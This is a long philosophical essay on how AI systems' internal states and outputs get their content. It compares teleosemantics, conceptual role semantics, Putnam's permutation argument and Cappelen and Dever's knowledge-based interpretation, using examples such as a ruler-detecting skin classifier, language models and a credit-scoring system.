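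Teleosemantic theories start from the biological idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in a heart that has stopped. Teleosemantic theories explain misrepresentation in the same way, as a failure of a state or its producer to perform its function.

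Functions might come from sources other than evolution. Papineau and Fred Dretske also appealed to learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Justin Garson goes further and counts processes that keep some things and discard others as sources too, even if nothing reproduces.

### The frog and the fly

Frogs dart out their tongues at small, dark things that move past them. In the wild these are often flies, but suppose a frog swallows a black pellet that someone rolled past it. The same signal in the frog's visual system triggers the tongue in both cases. Was the signal wrong about the pellet?

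If the state represents whatever it correlates with, it wasn't wrong, because it correlates better with "a fly or a pellet" than with "a fly". Jerry Fodor called this difficulty, which Joan's fox also raised, the disjunction problem.

The problem also affects research on neural networks. Some researchers have found that as models get larger, they organise their internal states in more similar ways, and have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such similarities can't show what any of the states represent. They also cite a later study in which much of the similarity disappeared after the researchers allowed for chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

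Millikan looks instead at how a system uses its signals. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving wastes energy unless there is danger, so the response must have persisted because enough past splashes coincided with danger. A splash therefore represents danger at that time and place, even if many splashes are false alarms. Similarly, the mechanism that moves the frog's tongue exists because it fed earlier frogs, and it fed them when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore represents food, and it misrepresented the pellet. If an experimenter rolled 99 pellets past the frog for every fly, the signal would mostly correlate with pellets, but it would still represent food because its evolutionary history would be the same.

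Karen Neander argues instead that the frog's signal represents small, dark, moving things. The frog's visual system responds to those features but can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have favoured it for responding to nutritional value. On this view, the signal was right about the pellet, but it would be wrong if brain damage made the frog snap at the experimenter's hand. Neander argues that this fits the way scientists explain vision, where the brain represents an object's visible features before anything deeper about it.

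Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to challenge Millikan's view. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in this state so much that they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. According to Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would willingly join a crowd of them to get near a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and argues that we have to separate what a state represents from what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as nutritious.

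Critics take cases like these to show that function leaves content indeterminate. Fodor argued that if all the small, dark, flying things around a frog are flies, evolution can't have favoured detecting flies over detecting small, dark, flying things. Dretske raised a similar problem about ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down into mud that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. It isn't clear whether their internal magnets then misrepresent where the mud is or correctly represent the direction of the magnetic field. For a time, Dretske held that a state is definitely about something distant, like the mud, only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it.

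### A classifier that responds to rulers

Training can serve as the selection process in a neural network. The algorithm keeps the changes to the weights that reduce the error, so many of the network's internal states exist because earlier versions of them helped it give the right output. Training therefore matters more to content here than on the view that the assessors' intentions fix what SmartCredit's label means. Training gives no function to a state that it never made useful.

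But a network can also get the right output for the wrong reason. This is called shortcut learning, and a well-known example is a skin-cancer classifier that responds to rulers, because doctors tend to place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them before they photograph it. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 photographs, with these invented numbers:

| | Ruler in the photograph | No ruler |
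|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 180 | 20 |
| Harmless | 40 | 760 |

A network that answers "cancer" whenever it detects a ruler gets 940 of them right. If a clinic photographs all of its 1,000 patients with a ruler, and only 50 have cancer, the network answers "cancer" every time. It has either misrepresented 950 harmless lesions as cancer or correctly represented 1,000 rulers.

If correlation fixes content, the output represents rulers and the network has made no mistakes. Dretske's theory seems to give the same result. He held that a state indicates something only if, under suitable background conditions, the state guarantees it. In the training set, only 180 of the 220 photographs with rulers showed cancer. The output therefore never indicated cancer, and training can't have selected it to indicate cancer.

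Millikan requires only that the output coincided with cancer often enough to be useful. The algorithm kept the ruler-detecting weights because of the 180 cases in which "cancer" matched the diagnosis. So the output represents cancer, and it was wrong for 950 of the clinic's patients.

Neander allows a system to respond to one thing by responding to another, as a frog responds to an object by responding to the light it reflects. So although the network can't see the cancer itself, its output might still represent cancer. If the cancers worried the doctors, who then fetched rulers, the network may have responded to cancer by responding to the rulers. But if one hospital happened to treat most of the cancers and also used rulers in all its photographs, the cancers didn't cause the rulers to be there, and the output represents only rulers. On this theory, we can't tell what the output represents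 without finding out how the rulers got into the photographs.

Shea's theory lets us ask what the network's internal components represent separately from what its output represents. A component's content depends on which of its relations to the world the system uses to produce results that selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. We could then say that a state in the middle of the network correctly represents a ruler and that the output wrongly represents cancer. Most engineers would probably describe the fault this way. But training kept both the middle state and the output because rulers correlated with cancer, so it isn't obvious why their contents should differ. The case for "ruler" would be stronger if the network also used the state to work out a lesion's size in millimetres, since the correlation with cancer wouldn't explain why the state was useful for that.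 If the state has only one use, the theory may favour neither "ruler" nor "cancer".

### Whether language models represent the world or only text

The skin classifier's training at least compared its outputs with real patients' diagnoses, whereas next-word prediction compares a language model's outputs only with text. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from the meaning people give them, and called this the symbol grounding problem. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who can look up each word but finds only more Chinese words.

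Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the vectors inside language models can represent things in the world. Drawing on teleosemantics, they give two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have the function of carrying that information because evolution or learning selected it to do so. They think a state can meet both conditions in a system that understands nothing.

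The information condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them of it. A model's states can carry information about uranium in the same indirect way, through text whose writers learned about it from other people or from instruments.

It is harder to show that the states have the right function. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for this mainly from later training on human feedback. In their example, judges prefer whichever of two answers contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. The training algorithm then keeps states that help the model give true answers, so these states acquire the function of tracking the facts. They can have this function even if the model is quite often wrong, just as a frog's signal can represent food even if the frog sometimes swallows pellets.

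*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that this training directs the states towards what people believe, not towards the world. The frog comparison supports this objection. If flies hadn't been nutritious, the frog's ancestors would have gone hungry and the signal would not have spread. But if the judges' beliefs had been the same but false, the algorithm would have kept the same states. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that facts about uranium usually help to explain what careful judges believe about it. This seems right for judges who check the answers, but less so for judges who prefer whatever sounds plausible. Their case is also stronger where engineers reward answers that a program can test. Code that crashes fails its test whatever anybody believes, although this training gives a model states about code, not uranium.

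Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about next-word prediction is more tentative. There are many more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Training may then select states because they track the situation. Their best example is a model trained on records of board games, and they expect the argument to work only in limited areas. One reason is that training rewards a model for matching the text even when the text is false. If a newspaper reports rain on a dry day, the model does best by predicting "rain". A record of legal moves doesn't have this problem, because the position on the board follows from the moves.

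Other philosophers think prediction gives a model's states content about text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that produces word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. According to the announcement of a talk with the same title at Umeå University, the algorithm is Word2Vec, which trains a small network to predict missing words from the words around them, then uses some of the network's weights as the embeddings. Mallory argues that an embedding represents facts about the contexts in which its word appears, and that it is also what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes something and directs a response, as an alarm call might.

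Mallory's embeddings also have a structure like that of Millikan's bee dances. When a bee's dance changes in length or direction, the place it represents changes correspondingly, and Mallory holds that the same is true of differences between embeddings and what they represent. These results don't settle the question for chatbots, because Word2Vec is a simpler model. It gives "bank" a single vector for rivers and for finance, and nobody trains it further on feedback. But if Mallory is right, teleosemantics assigns contents about text in at least one simple case, so anyone who uses it to argue that larger models have contents about the world has to identify what is different about those models. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of science to argue for a similar conclusion, that a language model represents a class of appropriate text and doesn't represent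 the world directly.

Grindrod objected to the argument from feedback on the grounds that a "relatively marginal procedure", which isn't what makes the models impressive, can't determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, and that quite simple animals have states with content. The objection is also somewhat weaker now that later training accounts for more of what models can do. Grindrod himself uses another part of Millikan's work, her theory of language, in which a word has a function of its own. People keep using a word because it does something useful between speakers and hearers. If a chatbot's words have such functions, they can be about the world even if its internal states are only about text.

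### Cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can be connected to the world without a camera or a robot's body, since training on feedback can connect even a model that works only with text. They also argue that adding a camera or body isn't sufficient, because it may play no part in selecting the model's states.

Their example for cameras is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions. This is in some tension with their own argument about prediction. If the easiest way to predict text is sometimes to track the situation behind it, then the easiest way to match pictures of dogs with captions about dogs may be to track dogs.

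The example for bodies is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the language model gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds. If the robot drops a cup, that doesn't affect which of the model's states survive. Other robots learn from examples that combine images, instructions and successful movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics as one example in a blog post that shares their paper's title. Training keeps some of its states because they help the robot act successfully, so the body can give these states functions that SayCan's language model could not get from its robot.

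### How an output says something of Lucie

SmartCredit's output could refer to Lucie and stand for the property of being high risk without saying anything. A list containing "Lucie" and "high risk", for example, doesn't say that she is high risk. To say that, the output has to apply the property to her, which philosophers call predication.

Cappelen and Dever draw on Peter Hanks and Scott Soames, who treat predication as something that thinkers do. For Hanks, it is sorting things into groups. His example is wasps trained with sugar to fly towards the smell of TNT. By flying to an object, a wasp in effect sorts it with things that smell of TNT. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an act counts as predication because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. SmartCredit's output would then apply "high risk" to Lucie because its function is to get the bank to treat her as high risk,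 whereas an entry in an index has no such function.

Soames adds that applying a property to a thing doesn't always involve commitment, since someone can imagine a thing as red without believing that it is red. A programmer who runs Lucie's file only to test the software may get the same output without anyone relying on it. Soames could say that the output applies the property to Lucie without committing anyone to its being true of her. Hanks thinks commitment is part of predication, so he would have to describe the test differently.

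Cappelen and Dever name three candidates for whose purpose determines the function, without choosing between them:

- **The designers' purpose.** The programmers built SmartCredit to tell the bank which applicants are high risk.
- **The system's own survival, or whatever corresponds to it in software.** SmartCredit stays in use as long as the bank is satisfied with it.
- **The purpose of the people and the system together.** The bank and SmartCredit may jointly aim at profitable lending.

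All three can explain why the output applies something to Lucie, because on each of them its function is to get the bank to treat her in some way. They differ more over what it applies. If survival counts, the output might mean that Lucie is the sort of applicant the bank prefers to reject, which could be true even if she would repay in full.

A program's purpose can also change. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a bank trains a program to predict which loans will default, and later retrains it to reduce the bank's losses. The program then makes more mistakes about default but fewer expensive ones. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the program has become a detector of costly defaults, in which case some of its apparent mistakes aren't mistakes. Finally, the programmer uses the bank's overall financial health as the only feedback. Profits rise, but nobody can say what the program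 looks for in an application.

We could say that the program looks for loans that improve the bank's health. Cappelen and Dever object that if a human adviser told us this, we would think he was withholding his method. He must be looking for some other property, and the bank's health is his reason for looking for it. The same reasoning suggests that the skin classifier detects rulers and that cancer explains why it does. This may be a good description of what a network detects, but the output need not represent the same thing. The adviser uses his method to tell the bank which loans are good for it, and if a loan he recommends ruins the bank, what he said was wrong even if he applied the method perfectly. The property that a program detects may also be hard to put into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a post that a network's states could have "alien" contents that don't correspond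 to human concepts.

### Swampman and the copied file

Swampman, a chance duplicate of a human being, has no history to give his states functions, so on this theory they have no content when he first appears. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same result for an untrained language model that matches a trained one by chance. Its text would look as sensible as the trained model's, but without a history, none of its outputs would be correct or incorrect. Even a short period of training would begin to give it content, much as Shea holds that Swampman's states could acquire content once he starts learning from what he does.

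An ordinary copy of a model has a selection history, so it isn't a swamp case. When a company copies the model's file onto a thousand servers, the weights on each server are there because training selected them in the original. The copies can inherit the functions of the original's states, as a newborn's heart inherits the function of pumping before it has contributed to the species' survival.

Teleosemantics also applies to the factory that downloaded the bank's loan classifier and found that it predicted breakdowns. Wings helped the penguin's ancestors to fly, but penguins' flippers no longer have that function, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function. On that view, the classifier's output is about loans when the factory first downloads the file. It gradually comes to be about machines if the factory checks the predictions against actual breakdowns and keeps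 the classifier because they are accurate. This answer doesn't depend on whether the factory's staff intended to start a new use, whereas the account based on Kripke did. However, it leaves vague when the change happens, and during the first week there may be no definite answer to what a score of 0.65 is about.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes two models with the same weights. The first was trained on text and then on feedback. The second was trained only on text and ended up with the same weights by coincidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that some states may represent things in the world in the first model but not in the second. No test of the weights or the answers could distinguish the models. Someone who doubts this view could look for content in what the models share, including how each relates its words to one another.

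## Content fixed by relations among words

According to conceptual role semantics, a word or thought gets its content from its connections with other words or thoughts. Two models with the same weights connect "uranium" with "reactor", "radioactive" and every other word in the same way, so on this theory their states would have the same content, even if only one of the models had learned from people's feedback.

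According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, someone who understands the word "brother" is prepared to infer that a male sibling is a brother and that a brother has parents. Conceptual role semantics goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use, and Wilfrid Sellars later treated inference as the central kind of use. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, says the theory explains "force" and "mass" well. These words have no definitions in simpler terms, so students learn them together by solving problems with them.

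Supporters disagree about how far a word's role extends. On a "long-armed" version, the role of "dog" includes seeing dogs and reaching out to pat them. On a "short-armed" version, it includes only connections with other words or thoughts, which seem to be the only connections available to a model that learns from text alone. Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth connect "water" with the same words, so a short-armed role can't explain why they refer to different liquids. Block describes a two-factor theory, in which the short-armed role is one part of a word's meaning and something else, such as the word's causal history, determines what it refers to.

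### Learning a word from its neighbours

Texts rarely spell out what follows from "brother", but they contain a lot of indirect evidence. In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth suggested that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. We can measure this by counting neighbours, as in these invented figures:

| | Near "den" | Near "hunt" | Near "pour" |
|---|---|---|---|
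| fox | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| vixen | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| teapot | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If we treat each row as a vector, "fox" and "vixen" point in the same direction, although "vixen" is ten times rarer. "Teapot" is at right angles to both. A language model learns its vectors by predicting words rather than counting them, but it uses the same kind of evidence.

Words can occur in similar contexts without playing similar roles in inference. "Hot" and "cold" both occur in sentences about soup and weather, but nobody infers one from the other. To capture these roles, a model must learn more than which words occur near each other. Training it to predict text rewards this, because "the soup is too hot" makes some continuations more likely than others. One can go further and claim that a word's position among other words *is* its meaning. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) points out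 that researchers can use word vectors to study meaning without accepting that claim.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take the further step, with some qualifications. They begin with terms that mean something to us but refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion". Even for ordinary objects, they doubt that meaning depends mainly on reference. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, consist of a barcode, or be larger than a house, and we would still call it a stamp if people paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept's meaning depends on how it relates to payment, letters and delivery.

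They then argue that a model can learn such relations from text, because people's concepts helped to produce the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Whether a given model has succeeded is an empirical question, and they think good performance on tasks that depend on these relations shows partial success. They still count reference as one aspect of a word's role, but an optional one that, like colour, matters for some concepts and not for others.

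"Prime number" is perhaps the best example for the view that relations among words fix content. We learn the term through its relations to "whole number" and "divide", not by having someone point at a prime number, and text can convey all of those relations. "Justice" is a little harder to explain this way. Just acts have no common appearance, but children learn about fairness partly from particular cases, such as getting the smaller slice of cake. Still, text contains many descriptions of such cases, along with people's verdicts on them.

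These words show that a word can have a meaning without there being anything to point at, but they don't show that "coconut" or "red" could have their usual meanings without any contact with coconuts or red things. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that human conceptual roles depend on sensory experience and social norms, so a model could copy the relations among words without getting the same meanings. This objection is serious for "red" but much weaker for "prime number", because it is hard to say what sensory experience would add to that meaning.

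Another difficulty is deciding which relations count. Suppose a model infers that anything called a bat is a bird. If every inference helps to fix the meaning of "bat", then the model doesn't mean what we mean by the word, and it may not have made a mistake about bats. Block mentions two possible solutions, which are to say that only some inferences make up the meaning, or to settle for similar meanings instead of identical ones. Similarity suits models quite well, because each round of training changes many relations slightly. But to measure similarity by counting the inferences two speakers share, we already have to know which of their concepts are the same, a problem raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry.

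Models can also make an inference in one setting but not in another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. If the fact is in the conversation, the same model reverses it easily. The inference from "parent" to "child" is about as good a candidate as any for one that is part of the meaning of those words, yet whether the model makes it depends on where the fact is stored.

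### The octopus

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment about an octopus. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. Eventually it starts answering one islander in place of the other, and the small talk goes well. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks for help fighting it off. The octopus doesn't know what a bear is, so it can't work out a useful reply.

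Bender and Koller understand meaning as a relation between the forms of language, such as written words, and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the forms. The thought experiment is meant to show that no system can learn meaning from form alone, however clever it is and however much text it gets. It also suggests that a new enough task will reveal that such a system hasn't learned meaning.

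The prediction has proved largely wrong. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and write working programs to specifications that nobody had written before. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill already cited models that extended stories and solved complex quantitative problems. Most of the remaining failures were stranger than the one with the bear. According to van Duijn and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was improbable. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them.

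Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a chatbot has read plenty of advice about bears. That would explain the chatbot's success without attributing meaning to it, but the bear example would then no longer support their conclusion. If a system could pass every written test and still lack meaning, the case against it would depend on their definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume that reference matters instead of demonstrating it. The argument also doesn't cover many current systems, because they take in images, or act and observe the results.

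A better test for the octopus would be to put several objects in front of it, including a coconut, and ask which one is the coconut. Piantadosi and Hill accept that it would fail. They compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H₂O. Those people couldn't pick out water by its chemical composition, but "water" still means something to them. However, they can pick out water in other ways, whereas the octopus can't pick out anything.

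### Three towns on a road

The coconut test raises a general problem for any theory that relies on relations alone. Suppose that three towns, Ashby, Brill and Corley, lie in that order from west to east along a straight road. All that a system learns about them is these true sentences:

- Brill is between Ashby and Corley.
- Ashby is not between Brill and Corley.
- Corley is not between Ashby and Brill.

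If "Ashby" stood for Corley and "Corley" for Ashby, all three sentences would still be true. Of the six ways to assign the three names to the three towns, two make all three sentences true. The sentences determine which name belongs to the middle town, but not which of the other two names belongs to which end town.

If "between" can change its meaning as well, the sentences no longer settle even which name stands for the middle town. Suppose "Ashby" stands for Brill, "Brill" for Corley and "Corley" for Ashby. With the usual meaning of "between", the first sentence would now be false, because it would mean that Corley is between Brill and Ashby. But if "between" means "to the east of both", the first sentence is true, because Corley is to the east of Brill and Ashby. The other two are also true, because neither Brill nor Ashby is to the east of both other towns.

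Putnam's permutation argument generalises this. For any way of shuffling the objects in the world, let π(*a*) be the object that replaces *a*. If each name that stood for *a* now stands for π(*a*), and each relation word now applies to π(*a*) and π(*b*) exactly when it used to apply to *a* and *b*, then every sentence keeps its truth value. In the example from PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, "cat" might apply to cherries. In his 2021 lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers counts this kind of indeterminacy among the reasons work on theories of content stalled in the mid-1990s.

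### How far richer structure helps

Adding the sentence "Brill is nearer to Ashby than to Corley" leaves only one of the six assignments if "nearer" and "between" keep their ordinary meanings, because swapping the two end towns would make the new sentence false. Three towns with the same spacing on another road would still fit, but facts about rivers and neighbouring villages would rule most of them out. A language contains an enormous number of such facts, so perhaps very few rival interpretations fit all of them.

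However, adding more detail cannot defeat Putnam's argument if what every word refers to is free to change, because the shuffle works for any number of sentences. We have to either exclude the strange interpretations or keep the meanings of some words fixed. David Lewis tried to exclude them in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), arguing that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what our words mean. Chalmers keeps some meanings fixed. On the two-tiered theory he favours, a fairly small group of basic states, such as perceptions, get their contents in some other way, for example from their function. Other concepts then get their contents from the inferences that connect them with this group.

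Studies of language models suggest that the relations among words in text are rich enough to fix much of what words mean. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2017 study that aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without any prior information about which words matched. There are about 10^2567 ways to pair 1,000 words with 1,000 others, so the relations must have ruled out nearly all of them. However, this method matches words with other words, not with the things they refer to.

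Other studies compare words with things more directly. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the vectors for colour words in models trained only on text were arranged somewhat like colours in human perception. Some ways of shuffling the colours would change this arrangement. For instance, the most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping them would conflict with what people write about light and dark colours.

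An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which van Duijn and colleagues also describe, comes close to a test of permutations. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small grid made of text. GPT-3 could then handle direction words that were not in the examples. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled the directions. Scrambling destroys the relations among directions, which rotation preserves, so GPT-3 seems to have learned those relations from text. The relations fit the rotated grid as well as the original, so GPT-3 needed the examples to tell which grid it was in.

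The results for places are similar. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the coordinates of cities from the activations of Meta's Llama-2. But they first used the true coordinates of some cities to learn how to read the others, so they supplied the connection with the globe themselves. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) presents a mapping from word vectors to the vectors of image models as an answer to Bender and Koller's octopus argument. That mapping also started from a few known pairs. This is good evidence that a system could connect text to the world with very little help, which their argument would not lead us to expect, but it isn't evidence that text provides that help.

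### Internalists who reject the models' meanings

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, do not endorse Piantadosi and Hill's view, although they are internalists. They are replying to Mandelkern and Linzen, who argued that a chatbot's "Peano" can refer to Peano through the history of the name. Baggio and Murphy object that this works at best for names and words for natural kinds. The history of "democracy" leads back to a concept, not to an object that somebody once pointed to. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and it isn't clear where a language model is.

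They also think words never refer by themselves; people refer by using words together with their intentions and their models of the world. On this view, a word is something like an instruction to the mind, and the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data. The difference is that the reader suspects Luke was trying to refer to someone. This describes the reader's reaction, but Luke's message would still seem to be about Peano even if nobody ever read it.

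Baggio and Murphy don't think language models have the cognitive systems that give human words their meanings. They therefore agree with Piantadosi and Hill that meaning depends on what is inside a system. But Piantadosi and Hill think the right relations are enough, whereas Baggio and Murphy require a mind that can place itself in space and form intentions.

One of their examples helps to show how these views differ. In it, a model learns only from ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, and becomes as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. Baggio and Murphy think it obvious that nothing philosophical would follow. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that the model's words don't refer, since nobody used the ants' marks to talk about anything. The example is more awkward for Piantadosi and Hill, who would have to say that the two models' words meant the same if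 their internal states were related to one another in the same way.

Baggio and Murphy still want people to be able to check a chatbot's claims. They worry that if its strings meant nothing, each reader would have to decide what counted as false. They suggest that an AI system's summary of research on electrons can be *about* electrons even though the system can't refer to them. The summary has the same subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This is a sensible rule for anyone checking the summary, but it makes the subject matter depend on how people use the word "electron", not on anything inside the model.

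## How to choose between theories when they assign different contents

The theories differ on what "high risk" means when SmartCredit applies the label to the reliable renter. SmartCredit has made a mistake if the label means what the assessors intended, but not if it means whatever best fits the cases they marked. If the label's content depends on what keeps SmartCredit in use, "high risk" may mean only that the bank would rather not lend to him. We can't determine which meaning is correct by testing the network.

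Philosophers usually test theories of content against judgements about cases. Most people agree that Luke's message is about Peano, which counts against any theory that denies it. But few people have such firm judgements about the renter. Cappelen and Dever especially need another way to choose, because they use several theories at once. They explain SmartCredit's label with Kripke's theory, its reference to Lucie with Evans's, and the way it applies the label to her with teleosemantics. Each of these theories can be adapted to a machine in more than one way. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing by asking what we want contents for. Their answer develops an older idea about how to interpret a stranger.

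### Interpreting a stranger

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out from these facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposes several constraints on the answer. We should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place. These should also make sense of what he does, so if his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea. And we should give his sentences meanings on which he generally tries to speak the truth.

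Donald Davidson's main constraint, which he called the principle of charity, is that an interpreter should treat other people as fairly coherent and mostly right about the world around them. If a stranger says "es regnet" when it rains and never when it is dry, we should take her to mean that it is raining, not that it is dry. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, stresses that this principle isn't optional for Davidson. An interpreter who allowed the stranger to be wrong about everything could give her words any meaning.

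These constraints are meant to help us find out what Karl thinks and also to explain why his thoughts have the contents they do. According to McGlynn (2012) in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, philosophers in this tradition hold that Karl's thoughts have their contents *because* an interpreter who knew all the other facts and followed the right principles would assign them those contents.

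Most of the constraints don't apply to SmartCredit, because it doesn't seem to have desires. The remaining constraint, that it should mostly be right, is too easy to meet, because assigning its outputs a broad enough content, such as "high risk or a renter", would make its mistakes count as correct.

### From true belief to knowledge

Timothy Williamson thinks that counting true beliefs gives the wrong results for people too. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), he argues that reference by its nature maximises knowledge rather than truth. In a later example of his, which McGlynn discusses, Emanuel wrongly thinks he can read people's characters and life stories from their faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger standing in front of him, and forms many beliefs that he would express with "she". What he believes about her character and life is all false of Celia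 but, by coincidence, all true of Elsie, a woman he has never seen or heard of.

Emanuel sees Celia standing in front of him and forms beliefs about her life story by reading her face. He is obviously thinking about Celia, but the life story he imagines happens to be Elsie's. If the best interpretation is the one that gives him the most true beliefs, "she" refers to Elsie, and only his belief that she is standing in front of him is false. Counting knowledge instead gives the right answer. Nobody can learn a person's life story from her face, so his beliefs about Elsie would be true only by luck, and he wouldn't know any of them. If "she" refers to Celia, he knows at least that she is standing in front of him.

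Williamson thinks this also explains why causes matter to reference. Seeing Celia lets Emanuel learn about her, and other causal links matter for the same reason. A purely causal theory can specify only that the link must be of the right kind, and it can't easily explain how we refer to numbers, which don't cause anything.

McGlynn agrees that Emanuel is thinking about Celia but doubts that knowledge explains why. Suppose Emanuel is looking at her reflection without realising it, so his belief that she is in front of him is also false, and he has no other beliefs of that sort. He still seems to be thinking about Celia, although he has no knowledge about her to maximise. Williamson could reply that the principle applies to all of Emanuel's thoughts together, so a single odd case can't refute it. But McGlynn points out that this reply would also weaken Williamson's own example, because it is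 a single case too.

### Whose knowledge counts

SmartCredit may have no knowledge to maximise, so Cappelen and Dever count what its interpreters, the people who use its outputs, come to know. They also apply the principle to theories of content rather than directly to contents, so the right theory for AI systems is the one that would leave us knowing the most if we used it to interpret them.

Cappelen and Dever call this a meta-metasemantic principle. If the history of the name "Aristotle" determines whom it refers to, a meta-metasemantic theory explains why the history, rather than, say, the speaker's beliefs, determines this. They count our knowledge because they think we attribute contents to AI systems mainly to learn things from them. They allow that if AI systems have interests, those systems might use a different principle to interpret each other or us.

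Eklund prefers one general theory of content to a hierarchy, and suggests that the principle may itself be such a general theory. This affects how we describe the principle more than whether it gives good answers.

### "High risk" and the bitcoin speculators

Cappelen and Dever test their principle on the choice between "high risk" and a rival property, being high risk *or* speculating in bitcoin. This rival differs from the one in the scoring calculation. SmartCredit judges speculators' finances badly, but suppose it is reliable about everyone else. It gives the same label to Lucie, who doesn't speculate, and to Simon, who does.

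If the label means "high risk", the bank can't learn from it whether Simon is a bad risk. If it means the wider property, the label is correct about him. So the wider property may give the bank more knowledge where there are many speculators, but "high risk" may do better where there are few, because it is more informative. Someone who knows that Lucie is high risk can work out that she has the wider property, but not the other way round.

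The bank's lending policy matters too, according to Cappelen and Dever. Suppose the bank never lends to speculators, so it only has to decide about Lucie. Being high risk is a good reason to refuse her a loan, but being "high risk or a speculator" isn't, which favours "high risk". Without the policy, the bank also has to decide about Simon. Neither content lets it know whether to refuse him, but "high risk or a speculator" at least classifies him correctly, which Cappelen and Dever count in its favour.

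We can check this by listing what the bank would know:

| The bank's belief | If the label means "high risk" | If it means the wider property |
|---|---|---|
| Lucie fits the label | known | known |
| Simon fits the label | not known | known |
| We should refuse Lucie | known | not known |
| We should refuse Simon (only without the policy) | not known | not known |

Each content gives the bank two pieces of knowledge, with or without the policy, so the policy makes a difference only if some knowledge counts for more. Under the policy, the bank refuses all speculators anyway and has no use for SmartCredit's classification of Simon. Without that classification, "high risk" gives the bank two useful pieces of knowledge and the wider property gives it one. If there is no policy, the classification counts and the two contents tie, though a larger number of speculators would favour the wider property.

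Another difficulty is that a bank that refuses all speculators has to know who they are. If it knows that Lucie isn't one, it can infer from "high risk or a speculator" that she is high risk and that it should refuse her. The policy then doesn't give "high risk" the advantage it was supposed to. Cappelen and Dever claim only that each consideration has some effect on the content, but the example shows that we can't apply their principle until we have decided which knowledge matters and what else the users know.

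### Can users decide what an output means?

Users' interests can help to choose only among contents that the output could give them knowledge about. This limit is a reply to the worry that content shouldn't depend on what people want to know. A bank may want to know tomorrow's share prices, but it couldn't learn them from "high risk" under any interpretation, because the output has nothing to do with share prices. The principle also gives a sensible result for the factory that downloaded the bank's classifier, since its staff can use the output to learn about machines but not about loans.

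The principle does less well with the skin-cancer classifier that responds to rulers. At the clinic that put a ruler in every photograph, the classifier always answered "cancer". The clinic can learn nothing from that answer if it means that the patient has cancer, but the answer is always right if it means that there is a ruler in the photograph. The principle therefore seems to favour the ruler reading, on which the classifier makes no mistakes.

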